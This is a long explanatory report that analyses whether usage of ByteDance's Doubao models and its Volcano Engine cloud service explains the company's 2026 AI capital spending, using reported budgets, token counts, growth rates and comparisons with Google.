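# Doubao and Volcano Engine usage as the demand behind ByteDance's 2026 AI spending

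## ByteDance's AI services and how running them uses computing power

ByteDance is a Chinese internet company that Zhang Yiming and Liang Rubo founded in Beijing in 2012. It runs the short-video app Douyin in China and created TikTok, the version for most of the rest of the world. Fortune puts TikTok's monthly users at more than 1.5 billion. Since 2023 ByteDance has also built an AI business around Doubao ("bean bun"), the name of both China's most popular chatbot and the family of AI models that runs it.

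In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that ByteDance planned capital spending of 160 billion yuan for 2026, a figure that SiliconANGLE's *TiKTok parent ByteDance to beef up AI infrastructure spending to $23B* (2025) and many other outlets repeated. The same month, ByteDance announced that its Doubao models were processing more than 50 trillion tokens a day. Whether this usage explains the planned spending depends on a few distinctions that news reports tend to blur, beginning with what the name Doubao refers to.

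### The app, the models and the cloud business

The Doubao app is a consumer chatbot that ByteDance launched in August 2023, ten months after ChatGPT appeared. Much like ChatGPT, it responds to users' requests with answers, search results, pictures or short videos.

The Doubao models are the software that produces those answers. Each model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, together with the rules for computing with them. ByteDance's research team, Seed, develops the models and says they power more than 50 applications, including the Doubao chatbot app, Coze (a tool for building chatbots and other AI assistants) and Jimeng (an image and video generator).

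Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business, rents out computing power and sells access to the Doubao models over the internet, usually at a price per token. Selling access this way is known as model-as-a-service (MaaS). A bank that wants an automated help desk, for instance, does not need to own any AI chips. Its software sends each customer's question to Volcano Engine, and the bank pays for the processing. More than 1.1 million companies and individuals were using this service by June 2026, according to the Chinese news site 环球网 (2026).

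The same model often serves both consumers and companies. Pandaily's *Volcano Engine Releases Doubao Large Model 1.8, Entering the Global Top Tier* (2025) reported that individuals could use the video model Seedance 1.5 Pro in the Doubao app, and that companies would get it through an API, which lets one program call another. The chips do the same work either way, but clips made in the app are part of the consumer load, the work that the models do for ByteDance's own products, while clips ordered through the API are part of the enterprise load, which outside companies buy.

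By late 2026, the Doubao name had become an even less reliable guide to which models a product used. Doubao Work, an office assistant that ByteDance launched in August 2026, lets users choose models from other Chinese developers. *豆包工作接入更多模型 并推出限时额度优惠* (2026), a report in the business newspaper 每日经济新闻, lists new versions of Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek among the models added that November. A product with Doubao in its name can therefore use tokens that no Doubao model processes. This doesn't affect the figures for 2025, when Doubao Work did not yet exist, but later figures should be read with care.

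### Tokens, inference and training

Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which Huawei Cloud's *What Is Token?* defines as the smallest units of the text, such as a word, part of a word or a single character. The model also writes its answer in tokens. According to Google's *Understand and count tokens*, 100 tokens make about 60 to 80 English words. For Chinese, DeepSeek's *Token 用量计算* gives roughly 0.6 tokens per character, so a 20-character question is about 12 tokens.

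Images, sound and video are also converted into tokens, and they can use far more than text does. The Chinese developer StepFun bills every image as 400 tokens, according to its *Pricing Overview*. At that rate, attaching one photograph to the 20-character question increases the input more than thirtyfold. These ratios are only a guide to Doubao, because different models split the same text into tokens differently, as China Telecom's cloud service, 天翼云, warns its customers. Comparisons of token totals between companies are therefore always somewhat rough.

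Inference means running a finished model to answer requests. When someone asks the Doubao app for a dumpling recipe, the computation that produces the recipe is inference. Training is the computation that produces the model or later improves it. Engineers feed the model an enormous amount of text and other material, have it predict what comes next, and adjust its weights slightly wherever the prediction is off. They repeat this across many chips, often for weeks or months, until they have a fixed set of weights that they can copy and use. Fine-tuning is a smaller form of training in which a customer adjusts an existing model with its own examples. Volcano Engine's (火山引擎) documentation, *火山方舟*, covers fine-tuning and inference in separate sections.

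ByteDance needs chips for both jobs, and many AI chips can do either, so a chip purchase alone doesn't show that users' questions made it necessary.

If ByteDance buys a server, the price is capital expenditure (capex), money spent on an asset that lasts for years. If it rents an identical server in another company's data centre, the monthly payment is normally an operating expense, like the electricity bill. EqualOcean's *ByteDance Targets RMB 160bn Capital Expenditure for AI in 2026* notes that companies typically book leases this way. A rented server can process as many tokens as one that ByteDance owns, but the rent normally falls outside the capital budget, and this alone can make usage and capex grow at different rates.

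### What happens to one request

When someone asks the Doubao app how long to boil an egg, it handles the question in broadly the same way as other chatbots of its type.

The phone sends the question over the internet to a data centre. Software there assembles the full input, which is longer than what the person typed. Aalborg University's *Tokens and Seats*, a guide for staff who use another company's models, counts three parts as input: the system prompt (standing instructions that the service adds and the user usually doesn't see), the conversation so far, and the new message. The software turns all of this into tokens and passes them to a server whose AI chips already hold the model's weights in memory. A large model may need several chips to hold its weights.

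The chips then do the computing in two stages. In prefill, they process the whole input at once, combining the numbers that stand for each token with the model's weights. In decode, they generate the answer one token at a time. Each new token depends on the ones before it, so a 200-token answer ordinarily takes about 200 passes through the model. Other software turns the tokens back into text and can send it to the phone while the model is still generating the rest, which is why answers often appear a few words at a time. CloudWeGo's *ChatModel*, which documents a way to connect other programs to Volcano Engine's models, lists this streaming as a feature.

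Once the answer is complete, the chips are free for other work, but the next request normally goes through the same two stages, even if the question is the same. Servers process many requests at once, which is far more efficient than processing them one at a time, because the chips can fetch a weight from memory once and use it for several requests. Each request still adds its own arithmetic and takes up memory while it runs. When the servers are full, users have to wait, or the company has to find more servers or reduce the computing power the model needs.

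Training behaves differently. The egg question does not alter the weights, and the model that answered it can answer ten million other people without any further training. In simplified form:

computing needed = training + (number of tokens × computing per token)

Processing twice as many tokens of the same kind takes twice as much computing power for inference, but doesn't change the amount used for training. ByteDance keeps training new models. It released Doubao 1.8 in December 2025 and Doubao 2.1 Pro in June 2026, so training uses computing power repeatedly, and could use a lot of it. The amount depends mainly on how ambitious the next model is, and hardly at all on how much people used the last one.

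### The claim, and two ways of misreading the token count

One explanation for ByteDance's spending is that Doubao usage grew so fast that the company had to buy chips and data centres to keep up. KrASIA's *ByteDance plans RMB 160 billion AI push* says the company is expanding its overseas data centres "as usage of its Doubao chatbot surges in China". The word "as" suggests a cause without quite asserting one, and the link is a little odd because the data centres are abroad and the users are in China. The South China Morning Post gave a broader explanation, repeated in The Daily Star's *ByteDance plans $14 billion AI chip purchase from Nvidia*, that computing needs were rising across ByteDance's apps, cloud service and language-model projects. Those projects presumably include training, which would require chips even if nobody used Doubao.

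Growing use of Doubao and Volcano Engine can increase ByteDance's AI spending because more requests mean more tokens, which take more chip time until the existing chips run out. But this doesn't establish how much of the 2026 budget usage explains. It could be most of the budget or a small part, and a misdescribed token count makes it harder to tell which.

ByteDance's announced token counts cover its Doubao models, not just the chatbot of the same name. News reports often mistakenly credit the whole count to the chatbot. The American Bazaar wrote in December 2025 that "ByteDance's chatbot Doubao processed more than 50 trillion tokens daily", and the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) attributed a later total to the "AI assistant Doubao". KrASIA's *Doubao usage surges past 30 trillion tokens* (October 2025) correctly attributes the count to "Doubao large language models".

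The app alone is unlikely to account for all the tokens the models process. TechNode (2025) reported that in December 2025 the app had just over 100 million daily users and the models processed more than 50 trillion tokens a day. If all of that came from the app, the average user would use about 500,000 tokens a day. At DeepSeek's ratio of tokens to characters, that is more than 800,000 Chinese characters, the length of a very long novel. System prompts, repeated conversation history and images would raise the average well above what people type, but hardly that far.

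Other reports attribute this kind of total to a single group of customers, but they disagree on which group. EqualOcean calls daily token usage a metric of "consumer use", while Cheng (2026), in *ByteDance-backed Volcano Engine says Doubao model hits 120t daily tokens*, takes the growth as a sign of "explosive enterprise demand". Neither label fits a count that covers both kinds of use, and the enterprise label looks especially doubtful for 2025. The Chinese financial newspaper 证券时报, in *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (2026), gives a 2025 total of 1,944 trillion tokens for large models on China's public clouds, with 49.5% on Volcano Engine. Volcano Engine's share works out at about 2.6 trillion a day. The Doubao models were already processing 12.7 trillion a day in March 2025, by Fortune's figures. If the public-cloud total excludes ByteDance's own apps, as its small size suggests, outside customers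 accounted for only a modest share of token usage.

The other frequent mistake is to treat tokens as requests. Global Times' *Token calls exceed 140 trillion* (2026) does so in its headline about China's national total, and CnTechPost's *ByteDance daily token usage tops 100 trillion as AI race heats up* (2026) writes of "daily AI token calls" at Volcano Engine. In programming, a call is a request. The wording probably comes from the Chinese phrase tokens调用量, "token call volume", which appears in the headline of 凤凰网科技's *豆包大模型的日均tokens调用量达到180万亿* (2026). Some Chinese texts go further. 扬帆出海's *火山引擎攻势凶猛,用AI把云重做一遍*, for example, attaches the counting word 次, "times", to a number of tokens, as if each token were a separate use of a model. If 50 trillion tokens a day were 50 trillion requests, each of the Doubao app's 100 million users would have to send nearly six a second around the clock.

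Cloud companies treat requests and tokens as separate quantities. 天翼云 sets one limit on a customer's requests per minute and another on tokens per minute, because a single request can use very few tokens or very many. In an invented but ordinary conversation, the system prompt has 300 tokens, each question has 20 and each answer has 200. The first request uses 520 tokens, with 320 of input and 200 of output. By the tenth, the input also includes the nine earlier exchanges, so the request uses 2,500. The ten requests use 15,100 tokens in total, of which the user typed 200.

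Some of those tokens take more computing power to process than others. A system can save and reuse its work on text it has already read, so much of the repeated input needs less computation. Some models also generate reasoning before they answer, which adds tokens the user may never see. Google's *了解词元并计算词元数量*, a Chinese edition of its guide for developers, lists cached tokens and "thinking" tokens on separate lines of the usage report, next to ordinary input and output. A rising token count may therefore come from more people, longer conversations or models that write more before answering, and the same number of extra tokens can require quite different amounts of chip time.

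Testing the claim first requires knowing what the budget covers and what the daily count includes, then how the load divides between consumers and companies and why video and AI agents account for so much of it. The chips needed for that load can then be estimated and compared with the chips and data centres ByteDance could get. The remaining questions are what else the budget pays for and how much the usage earns.

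## What the 160 billion yuan budget covers and how it grew in 2026

On 22 December 2025, the Financial Times reported that ByteDance had a preliminary plan for 160 billion yuan (about $23 billion) of capital expenditure in 2026, citing two people familiar with the company's plans. That was slightly more than the 150 billion yuan they gave for 2025. ByteDance did not respond to a request for comment, according to EqualOcean. In a notice carried by Business Recorder, *ByteDance plans to spend $23 billion towards AI infrastructure in 2026* (2025), Reuters said it could not immediately verify the report.

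No official figure exists to check this against. ByteDance is privately held and does not disclose financial details, according to the Reuters report *ByteDance plans US$20bil capex in 2025, mostly on AI, sources say* (The Star, 2025). One of its investors told the Financial Times that staying private gives the company more freedom to invest aggressively. Staying private also means that almost everything outsiders know about the budget comes from unnamed people.

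Just over half of the budget, 85 billion yuan, was for AI processors. EqualOcean doesn't break down the other 75 billion, but an AI data centre also needs memory, networking equipment, cooling and a building. Some of the 160 billion may not be for AI, since ByteDance also needs servers to store and deliver Douyin and TikTok videos. Reuters described the whole sum as spending on AI infrastructure, while Pandaily's *ByteDance Plans RMB 160 Billion in Capital Spending for 2026* put only "the bulk of the spending" there.

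The Financial Times described only one chip order, a planned test purchase of 20,000 Nvidia H200 chips at about $20,000 each. The total of about $400 million is roughly 3% of the processor budget. The US government had just agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, but China's government had not yet allowed the purchases. The two people said ByteDance's 2026 spending might rise significantly if it could buy as many H200s as it liked. ByteDance therefore planned the 160 billion yuan budget without knowing which chips it could get.

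### Why rent falls outside the figure

ByteDance also spends billions of dollars leasing data centres abroad. US rules restrict exports of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China, but ByteDance can legally use them in other countries to train models and serve customers outside China. These leases, too, are generally operating expenses, according to TrendForce's *ByteDance Reportedly to Boost 2026 AI Spend to $23B*. The data centre operator buys the chips and keeps them when the contract ends, so the purchase counts as the operator's capex.

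Spending abroad can still count as capex if ByteDance owns the assets it pays for. In January 2025, Reuters reported that about half of the 150 billion yuan planned for that year would go to infrastructure outside China, mainly data centres and networking equipment.

The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that ByteDance uses about a fifth of China's data-centre capacity, most of it leased from other operators, according to ServerNews' *ByteDance заняла пятую часть мощностей дата-центров в КНР* (2026). A company that rents a data hall may still own the servers inside it. The servers then count as capex but the rent does not, so the budget can include only part of a data centre's cost.

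The 160 billion yuan is therefore less than the full cost of ByteDance's computing, though nobody outside the company can say precisely how much less.

### How much of an increase it was

The budget grew about 7%, from 150 to 160 billion yuan, far less than the daily token count, which roughly quadrupled between March and December 2025.

The 7% increase is uncertain because the 2025 figure was itself a plan. Reuters first reported it in January 2025 as "over 150 billion yuan" in total capital expenditure, much of it for AI. The Financial Times reported the same week that ByteDance planned to spend $12 billion on AI infrastructure, or about 87 billion yuan at the exchange rate Reuters used. By December, reports on the plan described the full 150 billion as AI spending. If ByteDance did spend 150 billion yuan on AI in 2025, the new budget was nearly flat. If it spent closer to 87 billion, and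 the 160 billion was all for AI, the increase was more than 80%.

Even a flat budget adds a lot of computing power, because capex pays for new equipment while most of the old equipment keeps running. If a company with no servers buys 150 in one year and 160 the next, its annual purchases rise by 7%, but its total more than doubles, from 150 to 310. ByteDance already had equipment, so its capacity would grow more slowly than this, but still much faster than 7%. A small rise in the budget is therefore compatible with a large rise in usage, though this doesn't show that usage caused the budget to rise.

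### The two chip budgets

On 31 December 2025, nine days after the Financial Times report, the South China Morning Post gave a different chip figure. It reported that ByteDance planned to spend about 100 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2026, up from roughly 85 billion in 2025, if Nvidia could sell the H200 in China. Reuters relayed the report in *ByteDance to spend about $14 billion in Nvidia chips in 2026* (Rajan, 2025) but again could not verify it.

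The two reports appear to contradict each other, because spending 100 billion yuan on Nvidia's chips would exceed ByteDance's 85 billion yuan budget for chips from all suppliers.

The H200 condition explains most of the difference between the two figures. The Financial Times reported a budget for a year with uncertain access to Nvidia chips, and said spending could rise considerably if access opened up. The South China Morning Post reported the amount for a year with that access. The American Bazaar adds that the Nvidia budget was subject to change and was part of the wider AI capital plan. On this reading, 85 billion yuan was the starting point, and 100 billion was what ByteDance hoped to spend on Nvidia chips if both governments allowed it.

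If the 100 billion yuan for Nvidia chips replaced the whole processor budget and everything else stayed the same, capex would come to 175 billion yuan. If ByteDance also bought the chips it had already planned for, the total could reach 260 billion. Keeping to 160 billion would leave 60 billion for everything else, including processors from Chinese suppliers.

Limited chip supply is also a reason to treat the 100 billion yuan as a ceiling. At $20,000 each, it would buy about 700,000 H200s. According to TrendForce, Nvidia's first shipments to China were to total 40,000 to 80,000 chips for all customers, and orders for additional production were to open only in the second quarter of 2026.

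The figures for 2025 are harder to reconcile. If ByteDance spent 85 billion yuan on Nvidia chips alone that year, then 85 billion across all suppliers in 2026 would mean flat or falling chip spending. This is possible for a company that expected to lose access to its main supplier. Or the two newspapers' sources may have meant the same 85 billion and assigned it to different years. Nothing published since has settled which is right, so the 2025 figure is a weak basis for calculating growth.

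### What the sources gave as the reason

The two December reports also differ on why ByteDance wanted to spend so much. According to EqualOcean's summary of the Financial Times report, the company "seeks to catch up with U.S. competitors", and the chips are for developing AI models and applications. The summary mentions that daily token use had passed 30 trillion in October, but as background on ByteDance's market position, not as the reason for the budget.

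Chen wrote in the South China Morning Post article *ByteDance plans to spend about $14B on Nvidia's AI chips in 2026* that the company planned the purchase because "computing needs have climbed" across its apps, cloud business and language models. This is the most direct support for the usage explanation in the early reporting, but it doesn't separate users' requests from training, and it concerns only the Nvidia chips rather than the whole 160 billion yuan.

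### The revisions of 2026

ByteDance raised its first 2026 budget in less than five months. On 9 May 2026, Feng (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post article *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* that the new figure was more than 200 billion yuan, or about $30 billion, citing two people familiar with the matter. One of them attributed the increase to the company's "growing commitment to AI" and the rising cost of memory chips. The new budget also set aside a larger share for Chinese-made AI chips. Beijing had still not approved imports of the H200, so this was not the increase that the Financial Times had said might follow from free access to that chip.

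The phrase "growing commitment" at most implies usage, and could equally refer to a bigger training programme. The memory costs are unrelated to demand for Doubao in particular. To the extent that they drove the increase, ByteDance was paying more for the same amount of equipment.

Eighteen days later, Bloomberg Law's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) reported that ByteDance was discussing far higher capital spending for 2026. The figure was as much as $70 billion (around 470 billion yuan), about three times the December plan. ByteDance would pay for much of it from the roughly $50 billion of profit it had earned in 2025. The stated aim was to lead the Chinese AI market and challenge the top US companies abroad.

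The two May reports don't necessarily conflict. "More than 200 billion yuan" is the minimum for a plan ByteDance had apparently adopted, while "as much as $70 billion" is the upper end of what it was discussing.

Bloomberg also wrote that $70 billion would be more than double the previous year's spending. It would be more than triple 150 billion yuan (about $21 billion). Bloomberg may have worded the comparison loosely, but if it meant between two and three times, ByteDance's capex in 2025 was between $23 billion and $35 billion, and the original plan for 2026 was not an increase.

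In August, ByteDance was still considering the $70 billion and had discussed $100 billion for 2027 if economic and business conditions stayed favourable, according to a further Bloomberg report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *字节跳动获超过300亿美元巨额银行贷款* (2026). On 3 September, 凤凰网's *字节跳动获近300亿美元贷款，为今年亚洲第二大美元贷款* (2026) still described the $70 billion as under consideration.

| Date of report | Amount | Source | Status | Reason given |
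|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Over 150 billion yuan for 2025 | Reuters, in The Star | Planned | Defending its AI lead in China, strengthening its AI products abroad |
| 22 December 2025 | 160 billion yuan for 2026, with 85 billion for AI processors | Financial Times, via EqualOcean | Planned, preliminary | Catching up with US competitors |
| 31 December 2025 | About 100 billion yuan for Nvidia chips in 2026 | South China Morning Post, via Rajan and Chen | Planned, if H200 sales were allowed | Rising computing needs in apps, cloud and language models |
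| 9 May 2026 | Over 200 billion yuan for 2026 | South China Morning Post, by Feng | Planned | Growing commitment to AI, memory costs |
| 27 May 2026 | Up to $70 billion for 2026 | Bloomberg, in Bloomberg Law | Considered | Leading in China, challenging US companies abroad |
| 19 August 2026 | $100 billion for 2027 | Bloomberg, via 凤凰网 | Considered, if conditions stayed favourable | Expanding data centres and other AI infrastructure |

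The most recent news is from 2 December 2026, when Reuters, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent were moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese alternatives because new US restrictions threatened their supply. AsiaOne ran the story as *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Computing services are rented, so these budgets cover more than capex and shouldn't be subtracted from the $100 billion.

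### Plans, orders and money spent

None of the amounts in the table is a confirmed total of what ByteDance spent, though news reports often treat them that way. SiliconANGLE wrote in December 2025 that ByteDance had "spent" about 150 billion yuan that year. Tom's Hardware's *TikTok owner ByteDance to reportedly purchase $14 billion worth of Nvidia AI* also treated the 85 billion yuan for Nvidia chips as money spent, while The Daily Star called it an estimated allocation. Simonetta's *ByteDance ready to invest USD 70 billion in data centres and AI* spreads the $70 billion over 2026 and 2027, which gives a lower annual rate than Bloomberg's report of the same amount for 2026 alone.

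The Decoder's *ByteDance plans over $30 billion for AI expansion* mentions a $25 billion project in Thailand alongside the 200 billion yuan budget. The project's cost is almost certainly spread over several years, because it would use up most of that budget if ByteDance paid for it all in 2026.

Chip orders are firmer than spending plans, but suppliers may fill only a small part of them. By October 2026, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million Nvidia RTX PRO 5500 graphics cards, with a combined sticker price of over $35 billion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Stan (2026) wrote in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* that Nvidia might fill only 5% to 10% of the orders. At the sticker price, that would reduce the $35 billion to between $1.75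 billion and $3.5 billion across the three companies.

There is some evidence that actual spending rose. ByteDance's net profit fell by a single-digit percentage to $20 billion in the first half of 2026 as it invested more in AI, according to three people cited in The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*. Revenue grew around 30% over the same period, so costs must have grown faster than revenue.

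Profit is a poor measure of capex, though. If ByteDance buys a server for 5 million yuan and spreads the cost over five years, the purchase lowers profit by only 1 million in the first year. Renting a server for 1 million a year lowers it by the same amount. The fall in profit could therefore reflect a large rise in capex, a large rise in rent, or higher spending on staff and marketing for AI products.

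### The budget beside US spending

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest up to $725 billion in total in 2026, mostly in AI data centres and equipment, or up to about $181 billion each on average. ByteDance's original $23 billion budget was roughly an eighth of that average, and even the $70 billion under discussion would be less than two-fifths. ByteDance stands out much more within China, where Simonetta puts capital expenditure at 79.2 billion yuan for Tencent in 2025 and 126 billion yuan for Alibaba in the financial year that ended in March 2026.

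The spending gap with the US companies probably overstates the difference in computing power, because data centres cost less to build in China and the comparison leaves out ByteDance's rented capacity.

The gap in usage was far smaller than the gap in spending. According to EqualOcean's report, the Doubao models were processing more than 30 trillion tokens a day in October 2025, while Google was processing 43 trillion. ByteDance thus handled around 70% of Google's volume in a year when its planned capex was about $21 billion and the four US companies averaged more than $75 billion each. ByteDance and Google don't count identical tokens, and Google's parent, Alphabet, also builds data centres for a much larger cloud business. Still, companies with fairly similar token counts can have very different budgets, so a count of 30 or 50 trillion a day does not by itself imply a particular budget.

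## What the daily token count includes and how it rose

Outsiders know the scale of Doubao usage from one figure, the average number of tokens the Doubao models process per day. Volcano Engine has announced it every few months since May 2024, usually as "over" a round number. It rose from 120 billion to more than 180 trillion in about two years.

### What Volcano Engine counts

The first announced token count covered only text, with images reported separately. On 15 May 2024, Volcano Engine's president, Tan Dai, said the Doubao models were processing 120 billion tokens of text a day and generating 30 million images, 环球网 reported. By the spring of 2026 the count must have included more than text, because Tan attributed its recent growth mainly to AI video creation and AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks), according to TechNode. Volcano Engine has not explained when it began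 counting images and video or how it converts them into tokens.

*火山引擎发布豆包大模型2.1 Pro 豆包日均Token使用量已突破180万亿、两年增长1500倍* (李, 2026) reports a 1,500-fold rise in daily token use, from 120 billion in 2024 to 180 trillion. The 2024 figure leaves out images, but this probably doesn't distort the growth much. At StepFun's rate of 400 tokens per image, 30 million images would add 12 billion tokens, a tenth of the 2024 total. At 4,000 tokens per image, they would double that total, and the growth since then would still be 750-fold.

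The count almost certainly combines input and output tokens. Volcano Engine announces only one total, though it meters the two separately for paying customers because it charges different prices for them. In June 2025, it priced Doubao 1.6 at 0.8 yuan per million input tokens and 8 yuan per million output tokens for shorter inputs, 证券时报 reported.

Cached input is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to turn tokens into chips. Doubao 2.1 Pro costs 6 yuan per million tokens of new input, 30 yuan for output and 1.2 yuan for cache hits, according to 证券时报. For coding and agent work, the average comes to just 1.96 yuan per million tokens, as 张, in *Token调用量增长超10倍！豆包大模型2.1上线，Seedance 2.5预计7月初正式上线*, reports. If that average reflects the list prices, it reveals roughly how much of the work is cached:

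1.2 × cached share + 6 × new input share + 30 × output share = 1.96

The shares of new input, cached input and output must add up to 100%. If there were no output, new input would be 16% of the tokens and cached input 84%. If all the input were cached, output would be under 3% and cached input about 97%. The real mix must lie between these extremes. One mix that fits is 89% cached input, 10% new input and 1% output.

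In coding and agent work, between five-sixths and nearly all of the tokens are text the system has already processed. Volcano Engine has not said whether its daily count includes these tokens at full weight or leaves them out. If it includes them, a large part of the count's recent growth could be tokens that need little new computation. If it leaves them out, the same count represents a heavier load on the chips.

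Volcano Engine does not publish how the count divides between ByteDance's own apps and outside customers. The count seems to include use abroad, since in late March 2026 the Chinese business outlet LatePost reported a daily total of over 100 trillion tokens, mostly from within China, with overseas business growing rapidly. CnTechPost, which relayed the report, described the figure as calls to large models at Volcano Engine. Taken literally, that description would include other developers' models that Volcano Engine sells, and might exclude Doubao models that ByteDance runs elsewhere. Eight days later, Volcano Engine announced over 120 trillion for the Doubao models specifically. The two figures probably belong to the same series, but the difference in wording makes this uncertain.

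ByteDance also has not said whether the total includes its own engineers' tests or text that one model generates to train another. Both are technically inference, though no customer requests either. It is unclear whether "daily average" means the average over a month, a week or some other period.

Changes to the models can also move the count even when people use them just as much. In October 2025, Volcano Engine gave Doubao 1.6 four settings for how long it reasons before answering. *火山引擎发布豆包系列模型升级,披露日均tokens超30万亿* (datayuan, 2025) reports that the low setting cut total output tokens by 77.5% compared with the previous reasoning mode, with equally good results. A company that switched would get the same work done while adding far fewer output tokens to the daily count. The effect on the total was probably modest, because customers had been using the reasoning mode only 18% of the time. Still,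 tokens measure how much text and other material the models handle, which is only loosely tied to how much useful work they do.

### The announced figures

The table gives the main points in the series. The last column shows how long the count would take to double at its average growth rate since the previous row.

| Date | Tokens per day | Source | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 120 billion (text) | Volcano Engine, via 环球网 | |
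| Mid-December 2024 | Over 4 trillion | Volcano Engine | 1.4 months |
| March 2025 | 12.7 trillion | Volcano Engine, via KrASIA | 2.1 months |
| End of May 2025 | 16.4 trillion | Volcano Engine | 5.4 months |
| End of September 2025 | Over 30 trillion | Volcano Engine, via datayuan | 4.6 months |
| Mid-December 2025 | Over 50 trillion | Volcano Engine | 3.4 months |
| March 2026 | Over 120 trillion | Volcano Engine, via Cheng | 2.8 months |
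| June 2026 | Over 180 trillion | Volcano Engine, via 证券时报 | 5.1 months |

The announcements are consistent with one another. In October 2025, Volcano Engine said that usage had grown by more than 80% since the end of May. An 80% increase on May's 16.4 trillion daily tokens is 29.5 trillion, close to the "over 30 trillion" given for September. But the figures all come from the same company, so their agreement shows only that it has reported them consistently and possibly that it has used the same counting method.

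Another figure, 63 trillion tokens a day around the end of 2025, is less reliable. It comes from *ByteDance's Doubao LLM Daily Token Usage Soars to 120 Trillion*, an article on a minor website, which gives it as the level three months before usage reached 120 trillion. Better sources support the approximate size. TechNode reported that usage had doubled in the three months to March, which implies about 60 trillion at the turn of the year. LatePost reported a rise of over 60% in less than two months to 100 trillion, which implies roughly 62 trillion in late January or early February. Usage was therefore quite likely a little over 60 trillion at some point that winter, but the date is too vague to calculate a growth rate, so the table omits the figure.

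The table omits the 100 trillion figure for a similar reason. LatePost was probably reporting a milestone that ByteDance had passed some time earlier. If usage had grown from 100 to 120 trillion in the eight days between LatePost's report and Volcano Engine's announcement, it would have been doubling about once a month.

### How quickly usage doubled

Percentages are awkward for growth this fast, and doubling times make periods of different lengths easier to compare. The doubling time is the number of months between two counts divided by the number of doublings between them.

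From mid-December 2024 to mid-December 2025, the daily token count rose 12.5-fold, from 4 trillion to 50 trillion. That is 3.64 doublings in 12 months, or one about every 3.3 months.

From March to June 2026, the daily token count rose from 120 trillion to 180 trillion, a rate at which it would double about every five months.

Growth in that quarter was therefore clearly slower than in 2025, and it fell even further short of the pace in the first quarter of 2026. Yet when Tan announced the 180 trillion figure on 23 June, he said usage had grown more than tenfold in a year and showed no sign of slowing, according to 证券时报.

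The tenfold figure is correct. Daily usage rose 11-fold, from 16.4 trillion to 180 trillion tokens, close to the 12.5-fold increase over the year to December 2025. But a full-year comparison can hide a recent change in growth. If usage had kept doubling every three months, as it did up to March, it would have reached 240 trillion by the end of June.

Tan's claim doesn't hold even after allowing for rounding. "Over 120" could mean up to about 129 trillion, and "over 180" up to about 189 trillion. Growth from exactly 120 to 189 trillion, the combination most favourable to Tan, gives a doubling time of 4.6 months, or 3.8 months if the two measurements were only two and a half months apart. Even at that rate, growth was slower than in the winter.

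Tan was right in one sense, because growth was steady in absolute terms. The count rose by about 60 trillion between the turn of the year and March, and by another 60 trillion between March and June. For a company buying chips, the absolute increase matters more than the percentage. Steady additions of this size would require steady purchases of equipment, while usage that kept doubling every three months would require purchases to double too, unless the models or chips became more efficient.

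A single slow quarter is also weak evidence of a lasting change. The doubling time was above five months between March and May 2025, but growth then sped up for the rest of the year. One popular product release can make a large difference to growth over a period as short as three months. The published figures so far end in June, so they cannot show whether the spring of 2026 was another pause or the start of slower growth.

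ByteDance drew up its first 2026 budget when the daily token count was about 50 trillion. Extending the 2025 trend from there gives about 104 trillion at the end of March and about 185 trillion in late June. Actual usage was about 15% above that projection in March and almost exactly matched it in June, so the May budget increase did not follow a huge departure from the 2025 trend. ByteDance may have planned for slower growth and been surprised by the trend itself, but its forecasts are not public.

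The absolute increases are stronger evidence that usage is a cause of spending. The daily count rose by about 46 trillion tokens in the year to mid-December 2025, and by about 130 trillion in the next six months. Unless the average token needed much less computing power to process, ByteDance had to add considerably more inference capacity in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

### Comparison with Google

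In October 2025, Yahoo Finance's *ByteDance's Doubao doubles token use in six months* placed ByteDance "among the top global hyperscalers", the few companies with the largest cloud networks. This was fair by token count, since by December the Doubao models had passed Google's October total of 43 trillion tokens a day.

It is harder to establish whether the two totals measure the same thing. Google's total, like Doubao's, seems to include the company's own products. In *How China overtook the US in AI token usage* (2026), Yang Wei, who teaches strategy at the business school CEIBS, reports that other companies' programs requested about 14 trillion tokens a day from Google's Gemini models in the last quarter of 2025. That is about a third of Google's 43 trillion, so the rest presumably came from its search engine, chatbot and other services.

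Comparisons depend heavily on whether a count covers all usage or only API traffic. Doubao's 50 trillion is slightly more than Google's total and three and a half times its API figure, but only the comparison with the total is like for like. OpenAI's figures raise the same problem. Yang lists its usage at 8.6 trillion tokens a day in October 2025, among other figures for API traffic, while LatePost counted it among the companies above 100 trillion just five months later. OpenAI may have grown quickly, but a twelvefold rise in that time is hard to believe, and the larger number very probably includes ChatGPT.

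Google was the third company on LatePost's list, so by March 2026 it was processing more than 100 trillion tokens a day, as were ByteDance and OpenAI. This is the latest comparison available, but it gives only a minimum for each company, so the three can't be ranked. Differences in how much video each company generates could also affect the comparison.

### Comparison with China's national total

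In March 2026, Liu Liehong, head of the National Data Administration, said China was processing more than 140 trillion tokens a day. TechNode's *China's daily AI token calls reach 140 trillion* (2026) puts the figure at roughly 100 billion in early 2024. Volcano Engine's 120 trillion for March 2026 would be 86% of the national total.

Yang more or less accepts this share. Chinese models handled about 1 trillion tokens a day on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to many different models, and known sales by Chinese cloud companies were also far too small to explain 140 trillion. When ByteDance announced 120 trillion in April, Yang concluded that this accounted for the missing tokens and that ByteDance dominated AI use in China.

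This is a reasonable deduction if the two counts use the same definition, but Liu's office doesn't seem to have explained its method. The national figure of 140 trillion tokens a day must include a great deal of use inside companies' own products, because it is 26 times the sales of large-model services on China's public clouds, which averaged about 5.3 trillion tokens a day in 2025. The government is therefore unlikely to be counting only tokens that someone pays for, though Fortune (2026) quotes Liu's description of the token as "the settlement unit linking technological supply with commercial demand", which might suggest that it is.

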